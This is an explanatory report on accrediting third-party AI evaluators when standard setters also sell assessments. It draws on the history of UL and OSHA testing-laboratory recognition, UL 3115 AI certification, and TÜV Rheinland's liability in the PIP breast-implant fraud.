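# Accrediting third-party AI evaluators when standard setters also sell assessments

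## Who writes standards, who assesses and who accredits

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process, organization or person meets stated requirements, and reporting the result to others. It includes laboratory tests of electrical goods, meat inspections, and audits of how factories manage quality. Private companies and nonprofits do much of this work, and governments often rely on them. Outside organizations now do similar work for artificial intelligence, testing models and examining how developers handle safety. Demand for this work is rising. Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an independent external auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and they agreed to hire one by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will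 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Some of these outside organizations sell assessments against standards they also write. Other industries have long faced the questions of how such organizations should operate and who should vouch for them, and the vocabulary for discussing these questions comes from those industries.

### The chain behind a toaster

A standard setter is a body that writes requirements. For an electric toaster, it might publish a document that states how hot the outer casing may get and how to measure it. A laboratory then tests sample toasters and reports the numbers, without declaring the toaster safe. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, testing produces evidence, and somebody must then decide whether the evidence is good enough and put their name to a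 statement that the toaster meets the requirements. The manufacturer can do this itself, which the primer considers suitable mainly where a mistake would do little harm. When a third party does it, meaning a body that is neither the maker nor the buyer, the statement is a certification. The certifier may later take toasters from shops to check whether the factory still makes what the laboratory tested.

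An accreditor examines whether laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial for a defined kind of work, and accredits those that are. Others then rely on the assessment results, such as a government or a retailer that will not stock toasters without a certification mark. One company can fill more than one role, and many do. The US workplace safety regulator, for instance, recognizes private laboratories to check products used at work, and expects each of them to meet the international rules for both laboratories and certifiers. "Assessor" here means any body that tests, audits, inspects or certifies.

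The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish rules for each role:

- ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that they are competent and can produce valid results.
- ISO/IEC 17065, from ISO/IEC (2012), requires product certifiers to work competently, consistently and impartially.
- ISO/IEC 17011, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2018) adopted unchanged, requires the same of accreditors, and expects them to be independent both of the assessors they accredit and of those assessors' clients.
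- ISO/IEC 17043, from ISO/IEC (2023), requires competence and impartiality of the organizers of proficiency testing, who give several laboratories the same item to measure and score each result against a reference value.

No one oversees accreditors in quite the way that they oversee others. An accreditor attests to its own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, and other accreditors then check it. IAF (2026), the international association of accreditors, describes this peer evaluation as the basis of confidence in the worldwide system. A new body, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over that system from IAF and its sister organization for laboratories on 1 January 2026, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*.

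The retailer still doesn't get a guarantee. When the US institute circulated a draft of its primer, the testing company UL (2018) complained that the draft implied certified products always comply. UL said certification gives assurance "by creating an incentive to fulfill requirements". More importantly here, UL also corrected the draft by explaining that accreditation applies to assessors, not to the programs of rules they apply. An accredited laboratory may therefore be very good at applying a poor standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. Such a standard would not make anyone confident in the pot. An accreditor could confirm that the laboratory tested the cord perfectly without learning anything about the element.

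### What AI evaluators do

An AI evaluator tests AI models or systems, or examines a developer's safety practices. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) found that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so a buyer who orders an "AI audit" could receive a review of management procedures or a statistical test for bias.

Evaluations can be sorted by what the evaluator examines. In a capability test, the evaluator measures what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scoring the results. In a safeguard test, the evaluator checks whether the protections around the model work, usually by playing an attacker who tries to evade the monitoring or persuade the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In an audit of company practice, the evaluator reviews the developer's records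 and interviews its staff to check whether the company follows its own safety policy. The three kinds of results are related because a model with dangerous capabilities may be acceptable if its safeguards work, and whether they keep working depends on the people who maintain them.

Lawmakers have not settled on who should write standards, assess AI systems or accredit the assessors. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) lists proposals for audits of particular uses, independent verification organizations that certify models against set requirements, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders stationed inside AI companies.

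Any of these would have to cope with models being less consistent than ordinary products. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that a toaster behaves much the same from one day to the next, while a model's answer to the same question can vary with its version, its settings or chance. A developer can also change the model after the test. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, takes from cybersecurity, where products also change constantly, the lesson that a more detailed certificate may expire sooner. Evaluators may therefore have to give up some precision if they want their findings to stay valid for longer.

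The methods are immature as well. Fathom, which promotes independent assessment of AI, interviewed Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of an evaluation company, about a carmaker that worried its AI system would distract drivers. No test for this existed, so the evaluators had to invent one. Chowdhury said of her usual arrangement with clients, "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good." Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long chains of actions, are even harder to test. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, told Fathom that an outside auditor often has to test small components one at a time and then judge whether the whole system is probably safe. Many AI evaluators therefore already write the requirement and assess against it, because nobody else has written one.

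Anyone can buy a consumer product to test it, and an evaluator can try a public chatbot, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, its internal workings or the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who grant this access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Government involvement would not automatically fix this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists as undecided whether a proposed US testing body would have guaranteed access or depend on each developer's discretion.

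### How the conflict of interest works

Any assessor paid by the company it assesses has a reason to keep that company happy. If someone else wrote the standard, the assessor has less room to do so, because a regulator or a rival laboratory can read the same text, repeat the test and object. This check weakens at several points when one organization both writes an AI safety standard and sells assessments under it.

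An organization that both writes standards and sells assessments could write a requirement that only it can test, such as a pass mark on a set of test questions that it keeps private. Keeping the questions private also has a legitimate purpose, because a developer that has seen them can train its model on them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the organization is preventing cheating or shutting out competitors.

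The same organization might instead loosen the standard to win clients, since a developer that doubts it will pass can choose another standard, or none if the law doesn't require one. People would notice if the organization lowered a published threshold, so it is easier to leave something out of the standard, as with the coffee pot's heating element. A narrow scope can weaken an audit even when the body that sets the scope doesn't sell audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behavior much.

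Once the text of a standard is public, interpretation offers more room for favoring clients. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, suggests that an AI audit should check whether a system has mitigated its risks "to a sufficient degree". Someone has to decide what is sufficient. If a separate assessor interprets the word too loosely for a client, the standard setter can contradict it. But a standard setter that is also the assessor can issue an official interpretation under which its client passes, which makes the pass correct by definition. Yes-or-no requirements would leave less room for this, though few of the interesting questions about AI safety currently take that form.

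A standard setter can also shut out rival assessors by making it slow or expensive for them to license the text, get training, gain early access to revisions, or join the list of approved assessors. Without rivals, it has less reason to be lenient, because clients cannot get that certificate elsewhere, but it can charge more and nobody repeats its tests. Reforms that admit rivals lower prices and allow second opinions, but they also let clients shop for the most lenient assessor.

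Finally, the organization can sell advice and then judge the result. It knows its own standard better than anyone, and clients will pay for help in meeting it. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may not make the product it certifies or offer its clients consultancy, and the ban covers the rest of its legal entity and any organization it controls. A parallel rule covers certifiers of management systems, and European Accreditation (2021), the association of Europe's accreditors, quotes examples of prohibited work, such as drafting a client's manuals or giving specific instructions on how to build the system. A certifier may still explain its findings and clarify requirements, but clarifying a requirement is hard to distinguish from advising on how to meet it when the certifier wrote the requirement. A related company that the certifier doesn't control may also sell advice, provided that its staff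 take no part in the certifier's management or decisions and the certifier's managers and decision-makers take no part in the advice.

Accreditors face similarly firm rules. IAF resolved that it would not endorse accreditors selling the services of the assessors they accredit. So there are barriers between maker and certifier, adviser and certifier, and accreditor and assessor, but no comparable barrier between writing the rules and certifying against them. ISO/IEC 17065 calls whoever develops and maintains a certification program the "scheme owner", and a note to the definition states that this "can be the certification body itself". The introduction adds that the document is not intended to restrict the role of scheme owners. The certifier has only a general duty to identify risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or minimizes them. This could change, since ISO's catalogue entry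 for ISO/IEC (2012) lists the standard as due for revision.

### Why one organization might do both

There are decent reasons to let organisations that assess products also help write the standards. A laboratory that has tested a thousand toasters knows which parts melt, which products nearly failed, and how a product can meet the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. A committee that never tests anything learns this late, if at all, because much of it is in confidential reports. The argument is probably stronger for AI, because a committee could easily write a requirement that nobody knows how to test. If evaluators have to invent the tests anyway, they are well placed to describe what a decent test looks like.

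ISO/IEC standards also change slowly. Each needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 is still current. Slow revision does little harm to rules about how certifiers behave, but it would badly weaken a test for models that developers replace every few months. An organization whose own testers report a broken requirement could revise it much sooner.

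Assessment fees are one way to cover the cost of writing a standard, which takes expert time and often research. Once the standard exists, companies that paid nothing can benefit from it. Other sources of funding also have problems, and a standard setter that sells no assessments may still have a conflict of interest. ISO sells copies of its standards, but charges 179 Swiss francs for the 27 pages of ISO/IEC 17065, which keeps many readers away. Membership dues give influence to whoever pays them, and in AI the members with the most money would be the developers. Government grants depend on budgets and politics. Some proposals for a US testing body follow the model of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and assume that industry would pay. The Council on Foreign Relations sees an immediate concern about incentives in that arrangement too.

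The argument from learning supports having assessors share information with the standard setter, but it does not strictly require them to be the same organization. A separate standard setter could require every assessor to report failures to it, though assessors might not report candidly, because the reports would help their competitors and might embarrass their clients. The funding argument is harder to answer. A separate standard setter could charge a levy on each assessment that others perform. With no assessment business to protect, it would have no reason to favor its own clients or shut out rivals. But its income would still grow with the number of companies seeking the certificate, so it would still have some temptation to loosen the standard.

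Whether a combined organization deserves trust therefore depends a good deal on the arrangements around it, and four questions bring those out:

- Who writes the standard, and does the writer's income depend on who passes?
- Who chooses the assessor and who pays it? The company under assessment may do both, but a buyer, a regulator or a common fund could do either.
- Who checks that the assessor is competent, and does that check reach the quality of its results or only its procedures?
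- Who is liable when the assessment is wrong? ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier to be a legal entity that can answer for its work, but national law decides what it owes to a person whom a certified product has injured. For AI, Fathom considers the division of liability between evaluator, developer and deployer almost entirely unresolved.

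## Underwriters Laboratories: writing standards and selling tests

Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, began as a testing room for fire insurers. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, moved to Chicago to inspect the city's fire alarms for its insurers, and also checked the electrical installations at that year's World's Fair. Electric wiring was new and fire losses were rising. Merrill often found parts that he couldn't judge by looking, so he tested them. Two insurance organizations funded a small laboratory for him on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station, where he signed his first test report on 24 March 1894.

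UL's standards grew out of this work, because a laboratory needs a settled idea of what a fire door should withstand to test fire doors consistently. UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. In 1906 it started a label service for products that needed frequent checks, inspecting them regularly and letting those that passed carry its label. UL was now writing requirements, testing products against them and selling the right to show that a product had passed.

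Insurers trusted UL's mark because they had backed the laboratory and would have to pay for fires if it passed dangerous wiring. This incentive was limited because a fire insurer had less reason to care about an electric shock that killed one person but didn't start a fire. AIUC, which sells insurance alongside an AI standard, relies on a similar incentive.

Local inspectors relied on independent laboratories for a more practical reason. They enforced electrical and fire codes but couldn't test every appliance themselves. Manufacturers came to want the mark too. Their trade association told regulators in the 1980s that some of its members would not make any product without an independent laboratory's listing, as a matter of sales policy. Shops could easily use the mark to show that they had taken care over what they sold. Each group's trust in a mark gave the others a reason to ask for it,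 so a new laboratory's mark was worth little at first, however good its tests were.

### How UL lost its place in federal rules

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, in 1970. OSHA's rules required employers to use equipment approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", and gave two examples, UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory with its own roots in industrial insurance. Other provisions required approval from one of those two, such as the rule for fire extinguishers on trucks carrying explosives. OSHA had not defined a nationally recognized testing laboratory, so a rival had no way to prove that it was one.

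The rival that objected was MET, a Baltimore laboratory founded by electrician Leonard Frier in 1959. *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a sympathetic account in the trade magazine Compliance Engineering, follows the dispute over two decades. OSHA wrote a procedure for accrediting laboratories in 1973 but never used it, and MET applied in May 1974 without success. The Federal Trade Commission complained twice about the effect on competition. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled the next year by promising a new rule. In a January 1984 regulatory analysis, the agency conceded that it had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", but it then missed its own deadline.

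MET sued again in 1987. The government's lawyer argued that OSHA's duty to protect workers mattered a little more than one company's commercial interest. Judge Joseph Young said, "The continuing process of foot dragging has to stop," and gave OSHA 120 days to finish. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (1988) on 12 April, removed UL's and Factory Mutual's names from 23 provisions. Neither organization opposed this, and UL's representative had said at the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out."

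The lawyer's point had some merit, because OSHA found that the old arrangement had produced safe equipment. The harm was higher prices and longer waits. OSHA estimated that manufacturers spent $70 million to $100 million a year on tests affected by its rules, of which UL received $50 million and independent laboratories other than UL and Factory Mutual received $5 million to $10 million. Testing was a small part of a product's cost, so manufacturers would accept higher fees, and OSHA saw little incentive for anyone to contain them.

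Competing laboratories still faced unequal rules after the market formally opened. OSHA (2002) records that MET applied in April 1988 and won recognition on 16 May 1989. UL and Factory Mutual received five years of temporary recognition without applying, because OSHA feared a gap in which employers could not buy approved equipment. According to Compliance Engineering, MET could test only to a few dozen listed standards and had to wait, sometimes for months or longer, to add one. UL could adopt a new standard immediately and open laboratories where it liked. When OSHA let the temporary status run past its end date in 1993, MET sued a third time. In February 1995 the court ordered OSHA to finish its reviews of UL and Factory Mutual quickly.

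By then OSHA's lead auditor had written internally that some UL programs, which let manufacturers do part of the testing themselves, appeared to go beyond what the agency allowed. OSHA could hardly suspend the country's dominant laboratory. Instead, OSHA (1995) published a new interpretation of its rule in March, under which a laboratory could use a manufacturer's test data in some circumstances if the laboratory made the final decision and had no economic tie to the manufacturer. OSHA recognized UL that June. The interpretation may have been sensible, since nobody had shown that the programs endangered anyone. But the regulator had reinterpreted its rule to suit an assessor it couldn't do without, which is a good reason to have several qualified assessors before a law depends on them.

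### What a laboratory must show

The rule has changed little since 1988. Its current text, in eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, sets four criteria:

- The laboratory has the equipment, trained staff, written procedures and quality controls to test each type of product it wants to approve.
- It controls the use of its mark, inspects production at factories, and checks products in the field, to the extent that each product needs this.
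- It is "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors of the products it tests, and of the employers who must use tested equipment.
- It has effective procedures for producing unbiased findings and for handling complaints and disputes fairly.

OSHA itself decides which laboratories qualify. Its reviewers visit the laboratory as necessary, the agency publishes a preliminary finding, and the public has at least 30 days to comment. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the types of product for which the laboratory has shown competence. Laboratories pay the full cost of OSHA's reviews and audits. The agency had considered letting laboratories declare that they met the criteria, but commenters warned that incompetent laboratories would do so and employers couldn't tell them from competent ones. OSHA can also revoke recognition, and ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally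 Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports one such case. The next section covers the breast implant litigation, which tested whether an injured person can sue a laboratory.

OSHA, which does not write the test standards, found in 1988 that most of those in use for workplace equipment were UL's. UL had put them through the process of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that approves procedures for writing standards. In this process, a committee drafts or revises what is called a consensus standard. Its members represent several interests, such as manufacturers, users, regulators and testing laboratories, and ANSI's rules say no single interest should make up more than a third of a committee on safety. The public can comment on drafts, and the committee must try to resolve objections and offer a way to appeal. UL may run the committee and publish the standard,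 but it can't easily add a requirement that only UL can test, because its competitors and customers read the draft.

OSHA presumes that ANSI's safety standards are acceptable. It can also accept other standards developed with input from industry, users, consumers and government, and it can evaluate a laboratory's own alternative case by case. Under the Federal Register notice, a laboratory that uses a test standard it developed itself may need to examine products in use to check that the standard works. This seems especially relevant to new fields.

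UL's standards were open, so rivals did not have to write their own. OSHA (1996) extended MET's recognition to more UL standards, including the one for refrigerated medical equipment. MET's present owner, Eurofins, still has to tell customers that they don't need UL's approval to meet a UL standard. In 1995 UL held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and over 90% for components, according to Compliance Engineering. UL was probably helped by its familiar mark and by its temporary status, which Judge Young said perpetuated the advantages that OSHA had promised to remove. There were 19 recognized companies by January 2020, according to Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020).

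### What counts as independent

OSHA long applied the phrase "completely independent" strictly. Its policy presumed that a laboratory was under improper pressure if a manufacturer, or a manufacturer's major owner, held more than 2% of the laboratory. It could rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence.

OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) shows how hard that was. Curtis-Straus was a Massachusetts laboratory that the inspection group Bureau Veritas bought in 2005. The French investment company Wendel controlled Bureau Veritas and also owned part of Legrand, which makes electrical products. OSHA's case rested on this ownership, not on any faulty test. Curtis-Straus replied that Wendel stayed out of daily business and that it had "firewalls," including a separate board, outside auditors and a compliance committee. OSHA was not persuaded, because a majority owner can replace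 a company's managers, change its policies or sell it, even if it has not interfered before. The owner might also want the laboratory to fail a competitor's product, and checking only for lenient approvals would not reveal that.

Wendel had sold its whole stake in Legrand by June 2013, but the problem remained because it had bought into other manufacturers, including 98.1% of a maker of industrial bakery equipment, and as an investment company it would probably buy more. OSHA admitted that it lacked the staff to keep track. It changed its mind when Curtis-Straus offered to pay an outside monitor to follow its clients' mergers and acquisitions. Under OSHA's conditions, the monitor also looks for components from Wendel's companies and for products from their competitors, and reports to the agency. OSHA accepted the existing firewalls once someone outside the company could check them, and it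 made them compulsory. It also banned shared directors. OSHA renewed the laboratory's recognition in April 2014, almost ten years after the laboratory had asked.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, a manufacturer of children's products needs test results from a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The manufacturer may own that laboratory if the Commission finds that using it would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory must also have procedures that protect its results from undue influence, tell the Commission immediately if anyone tries to influence or hide them, and allow staff to report such pressure in confidence.

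A reasonable case for this approach is that a large manufacturer may know its own products better than any laboratory it could hire. The Commission also knows from the start whose interests to watch, whereas OSHA had to keep track of an investor's changing holdings. But the firewall depends heavily on employees reporting their own employer. A similar rule for AI would let a developer's internal testing team count as an accepted evaluator. That would solve the problem of access to unreleased models, but outsiders could not repeat the tests to check whether the team had given in to pressure.

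OSHA has since moved partway from forbidding conflicts of interest to managing them. In *Directive Transition Memo*, Jillings (2019) told laboratories that the agency would now judge complete independence by how well they identify, eliminate and control risks to their impartiality. Under a draft of the new policy, OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines*, a laboratory meets the 1988 rule if it meets both the international standards for laboratories and certifiers and OSHA's own requirements. At the same time, OSHA tightened its rules on factory visits, which laboratories must now make without warning (FM Approvals, *OSHA mandates unannounced audits*, 2020).

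These tests do not cover two conflicts of interest. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that certify their products, and OSHA has never treated the ordinary fee as a breach of independence. The rule also does not bar a laboratory from writing the standards it tests against. In 1988 OSHA knew that UL both wrote standards and tested products against them, and it decided to leave a working system alone. It relied on consensus committees to restrain UL's standards writing, and on its own reviews and the new competition to restrain UL's testing.

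### Who owns whom at UL

UL has since split standards writing and testing between separate organizations. In 2012 the nonprofit Underwriters Laboratories moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company. Since 2022 the group has consisted of three organizations. UL Research Institutes does safety research, UL Standards & Engagement publishes standards and runs the committees, and UL Solutions sells testing, inspection and certification. UL Solutions has more than 14,500 employees and 80,000 customers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

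In April 2024 UL Solutions listed its shares in New York. Latham & Watkins (2024), a law firm that worked on the sale, reports that investors bought 38.87 million shares at $28 each, about $1.09 billion before costs. The money went to the existing stockholder, UL Standards & Engagement, rather than to UL Solutions.

The standard setter, UL Standards & Engagement, owns most of the assessor, UL Solutions. UL Solutions (2024) reported about 38.9 million class A shares, the kind that the public can buy, and 161.1 million class B shares in May 2024. Class A shares carry one vote each and class B shares carry ten. UL Standards & Engagement holds every class B share, so right after the listing it had about 81% of the shares and nearly 98% of the votes. It has sold more shares since. One UL Solutions prospectus gives its voting power after the sale as 96.0%, and another gives 94.3%. Because of the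 ten-vote shares, its voting power falls much more slowly than its ownership, and 94.3% of the votes corresponds to only about 62% of the shares.

| | UL Standards & Engagement | UL Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Runs committees and publishes standards | Tests, inspects, certifies and advises |
| Owner | None, as a nonprofit | UL Standards & Engagement, with public shareholders in the minority |
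| Money | Its stake in UL Solutions, sales of standards | Fees from clients |

Owning UL Solutions helps UL Standards & Engagement fund its work on standards. It sells copies of the standards, but it doesn't have to rely on those sales or on dues from manufacturers, because the shares it kept were worth about $4.5 billion at the listing price. Ownership also ties its wealth to the testing business. It gains if a revised standard means that thousands of products need new certificates, since UL Solutions is likely to sell many of them, but it loses if the revision makes certification so demanding that manufacturers stop seeking it.

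The roles are legally separate, and it probably helps that different organizations employ the people who run the committees and the people who sell the tests. But the two organizations are still closely linked financially. OSHA's reasoning about Curtis-Straus, that a majority owner has control whether or not it uses it, also fits UL Standards & Engagement's ownership of UL Solutions. OSHA has no occasion to apply that reasoning because its independence rule concerns those who make, sell or use products, and UL Standards & Engagement makes none. There are also personal links. A former head of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the electrical code that inspectors enforce, wrote the board's letter in UL Solutions' proxy statement for its second year as a listed company. The writer described years of close collaboration with all three UL bodies. Someone with that background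 may be an excellent director, but probably knows the people who write the standards.

The safeguards that protect a toaster manufacturer from abuse are therefore mostly outside UL's corporate structure. Competitors sit on the committees or can comment on drafts, other laboratories can test to the same standard, and OSHA reviews all the laboratories. If UL interpreted a standard generously for its clients, a rival would have the knowledge and the motive to complain. UL's newest AI requirements have far fewer of these safeguards.

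### UL 3115 and the return of the combined role

UL 3115 is a set of safety requirements for products that contain AI. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples including circuit breakers, heating controls, object recognition systems, and customer service chatbots built on large language models. UL 3115 is "horizontal", meaning that it covers the AI part of many kinds of product and applies alongside the ordinary standard for each kind, so a circuit breaker that uses AI still has to meet the requirements for circuit breakers.

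The requirements cover technical matters such as reliability and risk management, ethical matters such as bias and privacy, and governance matters such as documentation and how the company manages the product after release. A certificate applies to one product in its intended use, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organization manages its AI work as a whole. The first companies to pass were Qcells and Omniconn.

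An evaluation begins with an agreement on the product's AI functions and intended use. UL Solutions then decides which requirements apply and reviews the user's ability to override the system, the company's quality and risk management, and its evidence on design and testing. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, chief scientist Robert Slone said that the company for now works entirely from documents the customer submits, but he also said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". If the first statement describes current practice, a certificate shows that the customer's evidence satisfied a reviewer, not that UL Solutions tried to make the product fail. Slone also said that a certificate covers a specific version at a particular time and doesn't mean the technology is free of risk, and that products need monitoring and recertification.

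UL calls the document an "outline of investigation", and Slone described it as "our new" outline. UL Solutions, which sells the certificates, therefore presents the requirements as its own, and they have not gone through the consensus process. UL was already doing this in the 1980s with what it called desk standards, which its engineers used at an early stage and which were meant to go through the full process later. Slone said something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL standard.

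The main argument for this arrangement is that UL Solutions can revise an outline quickly. The company says the outline aligns with guidance from international standards committees, which gives it some outside input. But nobody outside the company has to approve the text, and UL Solutions has no duty to answer objections. The separation of 2012 and 2022 put standards and certification in different organizations, but UL Solutions handles both for UL 3115.

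Rival certifiers are also in a weaker position than they are with toasters. UL Solutions presents UL 3115 certification as its own service and mentions no other body that offers it, so it is unclear whether anyone else may certify to it. The 1988 rule would not help a rival much, because it applies only where workplace safety rules require approved equipment. Even there, OSHA would have to evaluate the UL 3115 outline individually before a laboratory could rely on it, because the outline did not come from a consensus process. A developer can go to another evaluator with different requirements, but it can't easily find out whether a second reviewer would have reached the same result under UL 3115.

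Besides the certificate, UL Solutions sells training, advice on managing AI over a product's life, and checks on marketing claims about privacy, transparency and whether an algorithm gives reproducible results, according to its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*. Advice is an established line of business for the company, which reports "Software and Advisory" as one of its three divisions in *Segment Information*.

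None of this shows a breach of the international rule against certifiers consulting for their clients. General training is usually acceptable, and the company describes its advisory work in fairly general terms, as helping customers "understand processes related to AI development". The last stage of a UL 3115 evaluation is harder to classify, because it includes "remediation support" as well as the findings and the decision. If a reviewer finds a risk assessment inadequate and tells the client how to rewrite it, the company is then certifying its own advice. A later test of a physical product might expose advice that didn't work, but when the whole evaluation consists of reading documents, the rewritten document may be all that anyone checks.

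## TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants: when a certifier can be sued

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Under a 1993 EU directive, it needed approval from a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state to check products before they go on sale. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland had not written the requirements, so it didn't have the conflict of interest that UL Solutions has with UL 3115, but it had been chosen and paid by the company it was assessing.

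From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved industrial silicone gel, which Medical Xpress (2017) reported was seven times cheaper than the medical grade. The implants could rupture early, and the gel could cause inflammation. French inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports that PIP had sold about a million poor-quality implants, which harmed around 400,000 women. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin counted some 30,000 of these women in France, more than 18,000 of whom had their implants removed.

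French courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud, but the company had no money to compensate anyone, and its insurance covered only women treated in France. Many women therefore sued TÜV Rheinland, although they had never hired it.

### How the fraud got past the auditors

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Its auditors checked whether PIP had suitable procedures for designing implants, buying materials and inspecting finished products, and followed them, but they did not have to cut open an implant. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file, which named a gel from the American supplier Nusil, and certified the design in March 2004. Its staff made 13 visits between 1997 and 2010 and never reported a breach of the regulations.

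PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved gel before each visit. The company also deleted purchases of that gel from its computer records, but it did not alter its records of buying Nusil, the approved gel. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, Nusil purchases fell sharply from 2002, and PIP bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain Nusil gel, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV Rheinland's auditors reviewed the purchasing department on visits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

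TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials, including other Nusil silicones, for several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, count the implants that used it, and allow for old stock and canceled orders. The company argued that, under professional standards, auditors were expected to take samples and to go through the accounts only if something looked wrong. It added that nothing had looked wrong, because about 0.04% of PIP's implants ruptured between 2002 and 2007, which was average for silicone implants, and the rate rose only in late 2009.

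These are decent arguments against requiring auditors to reconcile every client's accounts, but they are much weaker for 2004, when the auditors only had to notice that the figure was zero.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court what the directive required.

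The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) partly favored each side. A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the device, which made it harder to argue that TÜV Rheinland was accountable only to PIP. The court left the conditions for damages to national law, as long as that law treated these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and didn't make them practically impossible.

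The ruling left a gap, because a certifier has to investigate only if it has evidence of a problem, and it may not find that evidence without investigating.

In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim (DW, *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants*, 2017). The lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. But in February 2020, in a health insurer's suit over the cost of removing implants, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could owe damages to patients under German law and sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg.

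French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon ruled against the company in 2013, and the company paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women before an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP : le certificateur TÜV n'a "pas commis de faute"* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned the Aix decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held the company liable, but only for part of the period. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that this contradicted both the Schmitt ruling and a January 2021 decision by the appeal court in Versailles.

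In a second group of cases, the Toulon court awarded about 20,000 women provisional payments of €3,000 each in 2017. This time the appeal court in Aix agreed. *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) records that the court accepted 13,456 claims and rejected 6,205 from women whose documents didn't prove they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

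The Cour de cassation ruled on both groups on 25 May 2023 and upheld the finding of liability. It reasoned that the mismatch between gel and implants was evidence of a problem. The auditors had reviewed the purchasing records, so they should have noticed the mismatch and made an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

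This partly fills the gap in the Schmitt ruling, because warning signs that an auditor missed in the records it examined now count against it. But it also gives auditors a reason to examine fewer records, since they are less likely to be blamed for warning signs in purchasing records they never opened. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence had avoided this problem by taking a stricter view, holding that a certifier of products already suspected of harming patients must check where the raw materials come from.

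The second ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), criticizes the auditors more harshly. They had recorded large, repeated departures from PIP's approved procedures in sterilization and complaint handling. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew closer to PIP. The court held the subsidiary liable too, although it was only a subcontractor and had not issued the certificate. Women outside the EU could also claim, because they had reason to trust the European safety mark on the implants.

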